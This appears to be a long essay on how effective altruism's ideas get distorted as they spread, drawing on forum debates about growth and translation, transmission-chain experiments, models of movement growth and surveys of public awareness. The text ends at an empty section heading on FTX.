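*Making Effective Altruism Enormous*, a forum post from July 2022, estimated that at most 10,000 people strongly embraced EA and called the movement at least a thousand times too small. The post argued that EA should aim to fund every intervention that does more good than giving cash directly to poor people, and then fund the cash as well. That would take at least tens of billions of dollars a year, more than billionaires could sustain. Ten million people, a thousand times the estimated 10,000, would supply $50 billion a year if each gave $5,000.

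Most of these people would have ordinary jobs that they liked and give perhaps 10% of their income. In the post, this is the normal meaning of earning to give, and it is far less demanding than the version in the 2013 headlines. A petroleum engineer, for example, could move into geothermal energy, where her skills are useful, and donate. She should not retrain as an AI safety researcher on the slim chance of being good at it. People would not all have to agree on causes, because the movement would need new opportunities anyway as donors used up the cheapest ones.

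A commenter objected that broadening EA would make its discussions less nuanced. The writer replied that losing "a few percent" of its nuance would hurt EA less than insulting potential allies does. The figure was a guess and is the weakest part of the argument. The writer also relies on EA's brutal honesty about impact to keep newcomers from mistaking a fairly good charity for one of the best. But honest comparisons only help people who read them, and many members of a movement of ten million would have learned about EA from a colleague or a headline.

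The most useful reply came from a commenter who also wanted EA to become enormous, but slowly. The commenter thought the community could stay nuanced while growing by 30% a year, but probably not while tripling every year. It would become a thousand times larger in 26 years at the slower rate and in a little over six at the faster one. The commenter argued that the eventual size matters more than the speed, and that growth stops earlier if people are left with a bad impression. Cotton-Barratt reasons the same way about inclination. Nobody in the discussion had measured how fast a community can grow before its ideas deteriorate, so the 30% figure is no better supported than the "few percent".

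An organiser of a university group in Colombia gave a more concrete example. The group's members agreed in principle that they should favour problems that were large, neglected and solvable, but in practice they mostly kept the causes they already felt attached to and found unmeasured benefits to justify them. The organiser struggled to see what difference EA's ideas had made, and was considering a more selective group. This is the clearest example of dilution in the debate, and it happened through discussions in a small group that was trying to reason patiently. But another commenter suggested that a Colombian group might be unusually well placed to work on Colombian problems, so some members may have chosen better than the organiser thought.

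### What "big tent" means

In *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)*, Luke Freeman (2022) argued for a movement that welcomes a broad range of views and presents itself as a question about how to do the most good, without requiring a fixed set of answers. Freeman worked at Giving What We Can and was writing three months before MacAskill published *What We Owe The Future*. He expected a surge of attention whether EA wanted it or not. He thought a big tent movement would also become larger, but he was not recommending reach for its own sake.

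His most telling example took place at an EA conference. A new member of Giving What We Can, who had begun helping to run a local group, left feeling "discouraged and embarrassed". They felt that they earned too little for earning to give, and out of place because they had no plans to change jobs. The member said the experience had poisoned their interest in EA. Vaughan rates conferences among the best channels for spreading EA ideas, yet this member came away from one with something close to the old caricature of earning to give. This is only one person's story, told second-hand, but it shows that accurate explanations can leave a bad impression even when people meet face to face.

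Freeman wanted EA's introductions to be both brief and high in fidelity. Thomas Kwa, the first to reply, doubted that EA could have both at a large scale. He described a trade-off between fidelity, brevity, scale and speed, where speed means how little time it takes to get one idea into shape:

| Format | Fidelity | Brevity | Scale | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long one-to-one conversation | Very high | Low | Low | High |
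| 80,000 Hours podcast | High | Low | High | Low |
| Pitch at a stall | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Short, polished forum post | Moderate | High | High | Very low |

Kwa's scheme includes reach, which Vaughan's components leave out, and it suggests that an organisation can recover some fidelity by spending more time on a text. A short text can be fairly accurate and reach many people if a good writer drafts it, shows it to friends and revises it repeatedly. Kwa thought everyone was already trying to get the best combination available. Freeman proposed using different formats at different points, with short introductions that clearly direct readers to something longer.

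Kwa also thought inclusiveness could damage fidelity. If a newcomer asks whether volunteering at an animal shelter has a high impact, a friendly EA may invent reasons why it might, leaving the newcomer with a false idea of what EAs believe. Freeman agreed that an honest answer was better, and would also tell the newcomer that people can have more than one goal.

CEA's chief executive thought that presenting EA as a question would make fast growth harder. He wanted the core members to reason extremely well and expected the average quality of reasoning to fall as people with less practice joined. Freeman feared that a narrow core would reason worse because it would lose people with different views.

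hbesceli's essay complicates both positions. From 2018 to 2021, while CEA was following the fidelity model, hbesceli ran its grants for local groups and judged them largely by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. Organisers who gave one-to-one career advice therefore had a financial reason to steer people towards careers that CEA would recognise. hbesceli now considers this a mistake, though its effects are hard to determine, and sees the general pursuit of growth as a threat to open inquiry. CEA has since made growth a priority again. The essay is an argument against Making EA enormous, but it gives no comfort to anyone who assumes that a long conversation is safe. An adviser with a quota can distort the question of how to do good in a conversation of any length.

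### Which assumptions the arguments deny

The adviser denies that people who don't hear about EA from EAs on social media will hear about it through a better channel. Vaughan assumes that distorted ideas do serious harm, but his exception for effective giving limits that assumption, because some ideas remain useful when people misunderstand them a little. Sotala argues that a part of EA can be valuable without the rest.

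*Making Effective Altruism Enormous* rejects the assumption that depth is worth more than reach, at least for raising money, and it alone argues that a broader movement would lose only a little nuance. Freeman disputes the idea that in-depth engagement will give people a good opinion of EA if the explanations are good.

These arguments are all consistent with first impressions lasting. Freeman warned that the impressions people formed in August 2022 would be hard to change, and the adviser wants EA to speak early for much the same reason. If people readily change their minds once they hear a better explanation, the cases for an official TikTok account and for turning down journalists both become less urgent.

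## Does conversation preserve ideas better than media?

Vaughan rated long personal conversations among the best ways to pass on an idea, but he did not measure what people take away from them. Psychologists and political scientists have come closer to measuring this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant passes on what they have learned to the next. These resemble the telephone game, except that participants can usually read the message at their own pace or discuss it normally instead of hearing it whispered.

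### Bartlett's chains

Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, made the method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One participant read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, and wrote it down from memory. The next participant read that version and wrote down what he remembered, and so on. The story became shorter, and the British participants altered or dropped parts that made little sense to them. Bartlett printed the successive versions without statistical analysis, so they are better evidence of how a story can change than of how often such changes happen.

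*Bartlett revisited* describes a more controlled experiment with lists of words. Some participants recalled the same list several times, while others formed a chain in which each person received the list as the previous person had recalled it. People working alone recalled about as many of the original words each time, but the number fell sharply as a list passed along a chain. Participants also "remembered" words that fitted the list but had never been on it, as someone who has read *bed* and *pillow* might remember *sleep*. The number of these false memories held steady while the number of real words fell, so they made up a growing share of what people recalled.

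A word list is much simpler than an argument. Still, the result suggests that someone who understands the case for earning to give could explain it several times without losing much, while people who heard it secondhand from her friends would lose more and fill the gaps with whatever seemed to fit.

Psychologists often credit Bartlett with showing that memory always distorts. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither his experiments nor his theory justify this claim, although he sometimes made it himself. He also reported cases of impressively detailed and accurate recall. Familiar material seems to survive better. In a later experiment, the urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker survived five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts", and people recalled it more accurately for a strict audience. Most listeners already know roughly how a ghost story should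 go, but they don't have similar background knowledge of replaceability.

### Fifteen chains of conversations

Bartlett's participants worked from written versions, so they could not ask each other questions. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people talk to each other about Triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about it and then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains with about 150 people in total and analysed the first ten positions in each. Only one participant knew anything about Triclosan beforehand.

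They then counted the separate pieces of information in each conversation. In the chain they presented as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces, the second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People in the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all 15 chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, a piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

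The chains also diverged. On average, 53% of what the first person in one chain said was not mentioned by the first person in another. By the tenth person, this had risen to 87%. One chain ended up focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

Opinions survived better than facts. Statements that Triclosan was dangerous outlasted reassuring ones, and people who considered it riskier tended to drop more of the reassurance, though this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' own views moved towards the balance of what they heard, with a stronger correlation of 0.55. Moussaïd and colleagues described this movement with a simple equation:

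new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

Here 0 means completely safe, 1 means extremely dangerous, and *s* is the speaker's influence, which the researchers estimated at 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.3 and hears a message at 0.8 therefore moves to 0.525. She then adjusts the message towards her new view when she passes it on. In their simulations, a neutral message that entered a group of worried people soon became alarming, and eventually the original message had almost no effect on what anyone thought.

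A speaker's worry may also have little to do with the subject. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study of conversations about Triclosan, reports that people who felt more stressed for unrelated reasons were more concerned about the chemical.

Enthusiastic local groups may not preserve EA's ideas. Like-minded people could pass on a strong feeling about EA, favourable or hostile, which Cotton-Barratt calls inclination, long after they had forgotten most of the reasons for it and most of what they knew about the movement.

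The experiment does not directly compare conversation with media, because no chain passed along the articles themselves. But a tenth participant who had read all six articles would presumably have known far more about Triclosan than one who had heard about it through nine other people. So any advantage conversation has must come from the quality of the first few exchanges.

### Reading the news and hearing about it

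The political scientist Taylor Carlson compared conversation and media directly in *Through the Grapevine* (2019). She had already run a written telephone game in July 2015, with 150 people at each of three positions. The first group read a *New York Times* article about the presidential candidates and wrote messages telling someone else about it. The second group read those messages and wrote their own, and the third group did the same with the second group's messages.

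The article contained 228 pieces of information, and the first group passed on only about 3% of them. Later losses were much smaller, with the average message shrinking from 53 words to 47 and then to 43. Outright falsehoods were rare at every stage; people mostly left details out or made them vaguer, turning "17 Republicans are running" into "many Republicans are running". Carlson did not pay participants to be thorough, so they may have been able to say much more than they did.

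In the 2019 study, 492 people read a Reuters article about American economic growth in the first quarter of 2017, and each wrote a message about it to a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The messages averaged 37 words. Republicans wrote more positively about the economy and Democrats more negatively. This happened even though Carlson had chosen Reuters for its neutrality and 74% of the writers said they were trying to inform the other person objectively.

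She then randomly assigned about 1,000 American adults to read either the article or one of the messages. They answered six true-or-false questions before and after reading. Those who read the article got about 0.4 more questions right afterwards, and those who read a message improved significantly less.

An important exception was people whose message came from a member of their own party who had answered more questions correctly than they had at the start. They learned about as much as those who read the full article. When Carlson separated the two characteristics, only the writer's knowledge mattered. This is the best evidence in her study for Vaughan's view, since it suggests that a short account from someone who knows the subject can replace a much longer text.

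But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Writers counted as more knowledgeable only relative to their readers, so readers who started with low scores were more likely to have a more knowledgeable writer. Those readers also had the most room to improve, and some would have scored higher the second time just by guessing better. The result held when Carlson excluded readers who had started with perfect scores, but not under some other definitions of a good informant that ignored what the reader already knew.

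Readers who learned the same facts could still form different opinions. The article, unlike the messages, made people less confident about the economy. Messages from Republicans and independents improved people's overall opinion of President Trump, but the article did not. Among Democrats, the share who strongly disapproved of him fell from 74% to 68% after they read a message from a Republican. Carlson therefore distinguishes learning facts from forming a judgment, and a movement that wants people to do both should test what they learn and what they conclude.

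Her comparison also reverses Vaughan's lengths. He compared a long conversation with a short article, while she compared a full article with 37 words that readers could not ask questions about. Her results provide little evidence about a long conversation with an expert, but they may be a fair guide to what a friend hears about that conversation the next day.

Carlson has since written a book, also called *Through the Grapevine*. According to a page about the book from WashU, where she works, information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes between people, but also more likely to mobilize them. Conversation could therefore help a movement grow while damaging its ideas.

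### How caveats disappear

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, found that people drop nuance when they pass on information, even when they have plenty of room for it. Vaughan had attributed the loss of nuance in short formats to a lack of room. In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, some people listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The forecast predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speaker gave either good or poor reasons to trust it. Other participants then heard the original or one of the retellings.

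After a single retelling, a forecast's direction had about 34% less effect on what listeners believed it predicted, and its reliability had 91% less effect on how reliable they thought it was. Good forecasts seemed less trustworthy after the retelling and bad ones more trustworthy, so listeners trusted the two almost equally. Graeber and colleagues describe the loss of reliability as about three times the loss of the claim in the 2025 text, and as more than twice in another version of the paper.

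Speakers who left out the prediction's reliability did so because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission, since the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals and fewer than 30% of them mentioned reliability. The speakers could also report the reliability when asked, considered it as important as the prediction, and had a financial reason to pass the message on faithfully. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the recording screen to cover both the prediction and its reliability, the difference between the two disappeared.

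The finding complicates Vaughan's argument that conversation lets people ask about what they have misunderstood. Graeber and colleagues also studied a large collection of everyday English conversations and found that people who request information almost never ask how reliable it is. When a question did hint at reliability, the answer was more likely to address it.

The caveat dropped from earning to give was of a different kind. "Only if you give to an unusually effective charity" is a condition of the advice, so a speaker who forgets it changes the advice. The 91% figure therefore doesn't apply directly. But Graeber and colleagues give an example closer to EA's experience. A 1994 paper on retirement savings warned that its data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from, and people turned its finding into the "4% rule" without the warning. The paper's author later said he was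 surprised by how quickly his caveats had disappeared.

Writing doesn't prevent this kind of loss. When American officials condensed a 2002 intelligence report on Iraq's weapons into an executive summary, they dropped several of its qualifications. A journalist summarising a philosophy paper may leave out the same conditions as a graduate describing it to her flatmate. The flatmate can ask questions, but only if she thinks of them. The reminder suggests a simple remedy for both, which is to tell whoever passes on the idea exactly which conditions to include.

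### Copying or rebuilding

Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and customs spread and change in populations, disagree about whether an idea must be passed on accurately to last.

According to copying accounts, ideas last for much the same reason genes do. Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs are "memes", which people copy from one another. A good version needs time to beat its rivals, and large copying errors at every step would destroy it first. A complex doctrine should therefore degrade in different ways in different places, unless texts and teachers keep the copies accurate. Vaughan's model is a copying account, and CEA's interest in universities follows naturally from it.

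The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people usually rebuild ideas rather than copy them. They treat what they hear as evidence of what the speaker means, and interpret it using everything else they know. In his example, people in a chain each copy the previous person's drawing. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, errors accumulate until the original is unrecognisable. If it is a five-pointed star, each person recognises it and draws a proper star, even if the previous one was crooked. Sperber uses the term "attractor" for a form that people repeatedly correct an idea towards.

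On this account, a complex doctrine should drift in a predictable direction, with different groups arriving at similar simplified versions. Those versions should be stable because anyone can rebuild them from a hint. This could explain how the crude version of earning to give spread, which dilution doesn't explain. A banker who gives away his fortune is easy to remember and to reconstruct from one sentence, while a comparison between him and the person who would otherwise have had his job is much harder to reconstruct. This is only a guess, since none of the chain experiments discussed here used EA's ideas.

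The experiments give each side some support. The Triclosan conversations became less alike as they went on, as uncontrolled copying errors would produce. Their tone also shifted towards what the participants already believed, as Sperber would expect. In *Bartlett revisited*, people kept falsely remembering words that nobody had shown them, which also looks like rebuilding. But one of Bartlett's best-known examples, a series of drawings in which a stylised design gradually turned into an ordinary face, has not been reliably reproduced. Later experimenters found no consistent tendency for drawings to change in this way, and in one of their chain experiments the drawings became less like faces.

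The two accounts imply different remedies. If copying errors are the problem, a movement should choose better channels and repeat the original often. If attraction is the problem, a better channel only delays the drift, and the movement should look for a version that people will rebuild correctly. On Sperber's account, cleverer wording might help more than Vaughan expected, if someone can find an easy version that includes the important conditions.

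Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution, have defended a less demanding kind of copying, in which a learner who hears an idea from several people can adopt what most of them agree on, so that their individual mistakes cancel out. This can't happen in a transmission chain, where each person has a single source, but it can at a conference, where each person has dozens. Mistakes cancel out only if the sources make different ones. If half the people at a conference share the same misunderstanding, hearing it repeatedly will make it more convincing.

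### How long the chain is

Whether conversation preserves an idea better than media can depend on how many times the idea is retold. Suppose that each conversation preserves 90% of an idea, while a newspaper article preserves only 50% but reaches all its readers directly. After six successive conversations, 53% of the idea is left (0.9⁶), so the sixth listener still learns more than a reader of the article. After seven, 48% is left, which is less than the reader learns.

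The point where they cross depends heavily on how much each conversation keeps:

| Kept in each conversation | Left after 1 | Left after 3 | Left after 6 | Conversation beats the 50% article for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 13 links |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% | 6 links |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% | 3 links |
| 66% | 66% | 29% | 8% | 1 link |

The 80% row matches the later steps of the Triclosan chains, and the 66% row matches how much of the forecasts' direction survived a single retelling. Neither figure measures how well people retain a doctrine. But if real conversations among EAs are at all similar to these retellings, they could lose their advantage over even a mediocre article after a few steps.

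The last listener understands less than the people before her, so looking only at her makes conversation seem worse than it is. Suppose one expert tells two people, each of them tells two more, and so on for seven steps. This reaches 254 people, about half of them at the final step. If each conversation preserves 90% of the idea, these people understand 53% of it on average, slightly more than the article's readers. The average falls below 50% only at the eighth step. Most people who hear an idea through a growing network hear it late, so the quality of the later conversations strongly affects overall understanding.

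The calculation also assumes that nobody discusses the article. If readers tell their friends, what they pass on starts at 50% and loses more at every step, so those friends always know less than people equally far along a chain that began with a good conversation. The article does better only by reaching people who would otherwise hear the idea after many retellings. An article with few readers but much secondhand discussion combines a low starting fidelity with the losses from retelling.

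Correction can keep losses from accumulating. If an expert restores the whole idea after every third conversation, no listener in the 90% chain falls below 73%. A listener who reads a good book on the subject is no longer limited by what her friend remembered, and can start a new chain from the book. But going back to the source may not be enough once people have formed a view. In a chain experiment on topics including nuclear power and food additives, showing participants the initial information again did not reduce the bias that had built up.

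Percentages also give every part of an idea equal value. A listener who remembers nine-tenths of the argument for earning to give but forgets that the choice of charity matters could do less good than someone who remembers only that condition. The calculation doesn't capture this difference, and the experiments on reliability suggest that conditions like this may be among the first details lost.

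### Experts and newcomers

Vaughan recommended conferences where people would spend several days with experts from the EA community. By contrast, the first speaker in a Triclosan chain had read six articles that afternoon, Graeber and colleagues' speakers had heard a one-minute recording, and Carlson's writers had read one news story. None of them could have recognised and corrected a common misunderstanding, or explained why a claim was true unless their source had told them.

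An expert can do both. She also doesn't have to recall a caveat from a single message, because she has probably used it many times. So the experiments shouldn't lower confidence in long conversations with experts by much. They don't raise it either, because no participant had such a conversation. The closest evidence is Carlson's result for better-informed writers, which has the weaknesses already described, and a finding from the experiment on nuclear power and food additives. In that experiment, people who knew more about a topic were less affected by the negative information they received.

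It can also be hard to get people to talk to experts. On a London School of Economics blog, Carlson (2019) mentioned work with Jaime Settle suggesting that people feel uncomfortable discussing politics with those who know more than they do, and so avoid it. People who sign up for an EA conference may be less shy, but the new members who most need an explanation may also be the least willing to admit what they don't understand.

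Much of the conversation that spreads EA also takes place among people who have only recently learned about it. Even at a conference, newcomers talk to each other as well as to experienced members, and they later describe EA to friends who were not there. The experiments resemble these later conversations.

A local group can preserve ideas or distort them. If an experienced organiser attends every week, she can correct members' misunderstandings before they spread. But if the organiser joined last term and learned about EA from the previous organiser, the group is a transmission chain with a new link every year or two, and a shared reading list may preserve the ideas better than discussion does. CEA's decision to concentrate on its best-established groups makes sense on this view, although the experiments can't show how many new groups it could safely have supported.

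## How lasting are first impressions?

Vaughan's argument assumes that bad first impressions last, and an expert can correct a misunderstanding only if people will still listen to her. One can use Cotton-Barratt's model of how movements grow to work out how long those impressions must last for publicity to do more harm than good.

### Four futures for a movement

Cotton-Barratt imagined placing everyone on a chart, with awareness of the movement on the horizontal axis and inclination towards it on the vertical. At first nearly everyone is on the left, because they have never heard of the movement. As they learn about it they move to the right, and some also drift up or down. Supporters are at the top right and well-informed opponents at the bottom right. Both influence people who are still making up their minds, so if a movement makes opponents early on, they can slow its recruitment later.

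Publicity moves many people to the right. Advocacy reaches fewer people but moves them up. Which is better depends on how the movement's growth will end, and Cotton-Barratt described four possibilities:

- Saturation: the movement has enough people to do all the useful work, as can happen when supporters raise money for a specific project.
- Acceptance: almost everyone knows about the movement and agrees with it, as with ending the use of lead in consumer products.
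- Controversy: almost everyone knows about it but only some people support it, as with abortion.
- Collapse: people turn against the movement or lose interest, and it stops growing and falls apart. His example was Marxism.

Under saturation and acceptance, the movement will reach a certain size whatever its members do, and outreach only decides how soon. Publicity is usually the faster way to get there. Cotton-Barratt calculated the value of speeding things up as follows:

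benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring all its future growth forward by a day. This is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 25 years of work for each recruit. If the movement will eventually have 10 million members, each recruit is worth about 2,500 years of work. This calculation only works if general awareness advances along with membership. Getting ten people who already agree with the movement to fill in a form would achieve much less.

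Controversy is different because the movement's final size depends on how people feel about it. Cotton-Barratt supposed that people's inclination towards the movement follows a bell curve in a population of a billion, and that only those at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average join. About 72,000 people would join, and lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000, an increase of almost half. The increase is so large because he put the threshold far into the tail of the curve. If a tenth of the population were willing to join, the same shift would increase membership by only about 19%.

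He thought EA was most likely heading for controversy, so he recommended advocacy in most cases. Publicity could still be better if attitudes were very hard to change, or if work now mattered much more than work later.

### Three hundred recruits now

Cotton-Barratt illustrates a bad trade-off with a movement of 10,000 people that is growing by 10 a day towards one million. A controversial act would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1% of potential supporters. At the movement's current size, 1% is only 100 people, so the act seems to gain more supporters than it loses.

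The 300 recruits bring the movement's growth forward by a month. A month's work from the 990,000 people who have yet to join comes to 82,500 person-years. But once the movement stops growing, it has 10,000 fewer members than it would have had. Over twenty years, it loses 200,000 person-years of work, more than twice the gain.

The answer depends on two assumptions, the 1% and the twenty years. The table shows the person-years lost under other values, for comparison with the 82,500 gained.

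| Potential supporters put off | Lost if the effect lasts 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

If the act puts off only 0.1% of people, it is worth doing even if they never forgive the movement. If it puts off 1%, it is worth doing as long as the effect fades within about eight years. The movement's eventual size makes little difference, because the gain and the loss both grow with it.

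The eight years begin when the movement reaches its full size, which might be long after the controversy. A movement of 10,000 that gains ten people a day is growing by about 37% a year, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would take about fifteen years to reach a million. Even if the movement were 1% smaller throughout those years, the bad impression would have to last about twenty years before the loss exceeded the gain. Few people hold a grudge against a social movement for that long because of one stunt. But the impression could last even after the people first offended had forgotten the stunt, if they had already passed their dislike on to others.

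Cotton-Barratt also estimated the dollar value of outreach for EA itself. A new member was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion about $600,000. When he assumed that changes of opinion fade over time and as they spread to new people, the second figure fell to about $150,000. That took an improved opinion from twice the value of a new member to half. He said he had basically pulled these numbers out of his head, so they shouldn't settle anything, but they show that his preference for advocacy depends heavily on whether opinions persist.

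### Waiting to translate

Benjamin Todd was much more confident that impressions last. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), he argued that the movement should delay mass outreach in Chinese and most other languages. He had spent part of the previous year studying the prospects for EA in China. He had also helped promote EA in Britain and the United States, where he thought 80,000 Hours had made mistakes that were still hard to undo. His example was the organization's reputation for earning to give. He thought the movement could still get its first message right in languages that had no material about EA.

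He argued that lock-in happens because websites and articles stay online for years and because first impressions are hard to change. These are separate problems. If old articles keep misleading new readers, the movement can publish something better and try to get it noticed. That won't help much if people who read the old articles refuse to change their minds. The survival of the earning-to-give stereotype doesn't show which problem was responsible, since the people who believed it in 2018 may not have been the same people who believed it in 2013.

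Todd's examples of translation problems were convincing:

- The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign, and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome.
- One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.
- English introductions often recommended charities working in Africa, but international giving was much rarer in China, and foreign non-profits could not legally raise money there.
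- Chinese writers used more historical analogies and ancient quotations. Instead of Peter Singer, an author might quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern for others around 400 BC.

The English texts were also out of date. Todd thought *Doing Good Better* focused too much on donations and global health, so a faithful translation would give Chinese readers an impression the movement was already trying to correct in English.

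He proposed to begin with friends, existing members who spoke the language, and their contacts. Once about 100 people were involved, they could start writing materials and test them on people they knew. They would publish only after a lot of testing, preferably in books and podcasts. He thought the slow start would do little harm, partly because he believed one highly engaged person could achieve a hundred times as much as a casual supporter.

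He also cited a survey in which EAs most often said a personal referral had brought them in, while the media had played a comparatively small part. A commenter pointed out that EA had received hardly any mass-media coverage in the previous few years, so the survey could not show how many people a big story might attract.

A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but warned that personal outreach has its own risks in China. About ten years earlier, the reader's missionary friends had reported that police monitored their meetings and sometimes harassed them. A movement that recruits privately could attract more suspicion than one that publishes a book.

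### Germany and the Czech Republic

A commenter with experience of the Effective Altruism Foundation's work in Germany and Switzerland strongly supported Todd, saying it had been hard to persuade people there that EA was about more than donating to GiveWell's recommended charities. Many also saw the movement as a way to put Peter Singer's philosophy into practice, and articles about it often quoted his controversial views on infanticide. *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book on EA had German editions, but much of the more advanced material existed only in English.

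This is the best case for lock-in outside the English-speaking world, though it is less clear than it looks. German journalists kept asking members about charitable donations, and the members needed practice to steer interviews towards other topics. So each new article may have created the misunderstanding afresh in its readers. A later start would have prevented this only if the members had used the delay to practise or to translate the advanced material.

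David Moss, who was studying the movement's local groups at the time, replied that most of Todd's arguments were against mass outreach and had little to do with translation. The group leaders he knew wanted texts in their own languages to discuss with a few members. Without them, he said, the groups would have to struggle through English texts or make up their own version of EA, which ought to worry anyone who cares about fidelity. Todd answered that in practice people made their translations public, by releasing a translated *Doing Good Better* or creating a website.

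Moss also distinguished between the public's impression of EA and that of individual EAs, which Todd's essay doesn't do. He accepted that the public in English-speaking countries associated EA with charity and earning to give, and that this might be impossible to reverse. But he thought it was unclear how far individual EAs who had read *Doing Good Better* were locked in to the book's view of the movement. If such readers are easy to correct, an outdated translation will do little harm in a discussion group. Another commenter had several times needed to tell new members who had just read the book that EAs no longer believed some of it. A third thought that the book's emphasis on charity wasn't a problem at all in small groups.

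Moss added that the waiting might never end, because EA's ideas would keep changing and the next introduction would also need revision within a few years. He wondered whether people would soon make the same complaints about the 80,000 Hours podcast as about *Doing Good Better*. If so, a movement that waits until its message is final will never publish anything, and each delay adds years in which nobody in the country hears about it.

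An organiser from the Czech Republic described a quicker start. Czech EAs had used very short messages in the mass media, a few translated articles for people who wanted to know more, and conferences for most of the content. Todd replied that they had partly followed his advice, since their founders already knew the English material well, and asked how accurate the press coverage had been. The organiser, who was not a neutral judge, said it had been reasonably accurate with one exception, and that some misconceptions were unavoidable with a name like "effective altruism".

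The organiser's stronger argument was that people might lose interest if the movement asked them to wait and spend years building connections first, when they could be doing machine learning research or founding companies instead. Building connections was also expensive. Without other income, the organiser would have spent more than a month's disposable income on the trip to a conference in Oxford, even with a large discount on the fee.

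### What translators did next

In January 2022, Todd added a comment revising his view. He still thought he had been right about countries such as China and Russia, but said he might have been too negative about smaller countries with more familiar cultures. He wished he had emphasised the importance of expanding into new languages, by building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it. He also thought the movement was now better prepared for mass outreach in general. His reasons were that EA had improved its position and that the easiest opportunities in English-speaking countries might be running out. He did not say that lock-in had turned out to be weaker than he had feared.

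Open Philanthropy soon began to fund translations. In August 2022, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022) invited applications from translators of material on EA, AI safety and global catastrophic risks. By November 2023 the foundation had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000. Waldmann then announced that it would stop funding part-time translators and look for people who wanted to translate full-time. This was closer to what Todd had recommended, but she attributed the change to her team's limited capacity and did not mention any harm from bad translations.

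The foundation's spending had reached about $1,766,000 by April 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. The languages listed on the page include Japanese, Russian and Arabic, but not Chinese. Todd had advised waiting longest for these four languages.

Some of these languages now have a lot of material. *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* describes a Spanish site with more than 650,000 words of translated articles, all also available as audio. *Translations in Brazil* reports a smaller Portuguese project of about 56,100 words, which had stressful delays. Its organiser had heard that advertising would be useless but came to disagree, at least about well-timed campaigns. Todd had feared that translators would stop at one outdated introduction, and these projects show that they need not. We can't tell from word counts whether readers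 understood EA better than the Germans who had only the two books.

Waiting also gave other people room to describe the movement's ideas. In 2022, a German who searched online for "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future should be a key priority, found no explanation from the movement. She did find articles in two major newspapers that portrayed the idea as out of touch with reality and potentially dangerous.

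### How many people have an impression at all

A bad first impression of effective altruism can only last among people who have heard of it, and surveys suggest that few American adults have. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often studies the EA movement, has repeatedly asked them about it. In its 2024 and 2025 surveys, 12% said they knew of effective altruism, but 8% also said they knew of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

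The researchers therefore asked people to explain what effective altruism meant. An answer met the looser standard if it was vague but probably came from someone who had encountered EA, and the stricter one if it was too specific to be a guess.

| Survey of US adults | Respondents | Looser standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | about 1,300 | 3% | about 1% |
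| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The fall after 2022 doesn't mean Americans forgot about EA. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, the report on the first survey, warned that even the strict figure was probably too high, because some respondents seemed to have looked up the term. The researchers had added checks against this by the time of *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, and they considered the October 2023 results roughly in line with the earlier ones, with no dramatic rise in awareness.

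After more than a decade of TED talks, bestselling books and newspaper features, at least 98% of American adults probably had no real impression of EA. The remaining 1–2% is roughly three to five million people, far more than the movement has members, and they are disproportionately young, well paid and highly educated. Rethink Priorities' work at elite American universities suggested that awareness there could be over 10%, but most students at such universities still have no first impression to correct. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, a 2022 survey of 938 students at New York University, found that 7.4% could explain what EA was and 82.1% clearly did not know.

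An organisation can reasonably take such numbers as a reason for either caution or more outreach. Todd argues for care because so few people know about EA that the movement can still introduce itself properly to nearly everyone. But low awareness also means that past mistakes have done limited damage, and that recruitment may suffer more from obscurity than from a bad reputation. A commenter on one of Rethink Priorities' later reports said that the low awareness in America had led their organisation to commission similar research in the Netherlands, and that it had already moved some resources to raising awareness among new audiences.

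The surveys don't show how many people still equate EA with earning to give. The definitions that respondents wrote might have answered this, but the researchers wanted to know whether people had encountered EA, not whether they understood it, and in 2022 they deliberately didn't penalize misconceptions. The evidence for the best-known example of lock-in therefore still comes from EAs like Todd, who kept meeting people who thought EA meant earning to give.

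### The collapse of FTX

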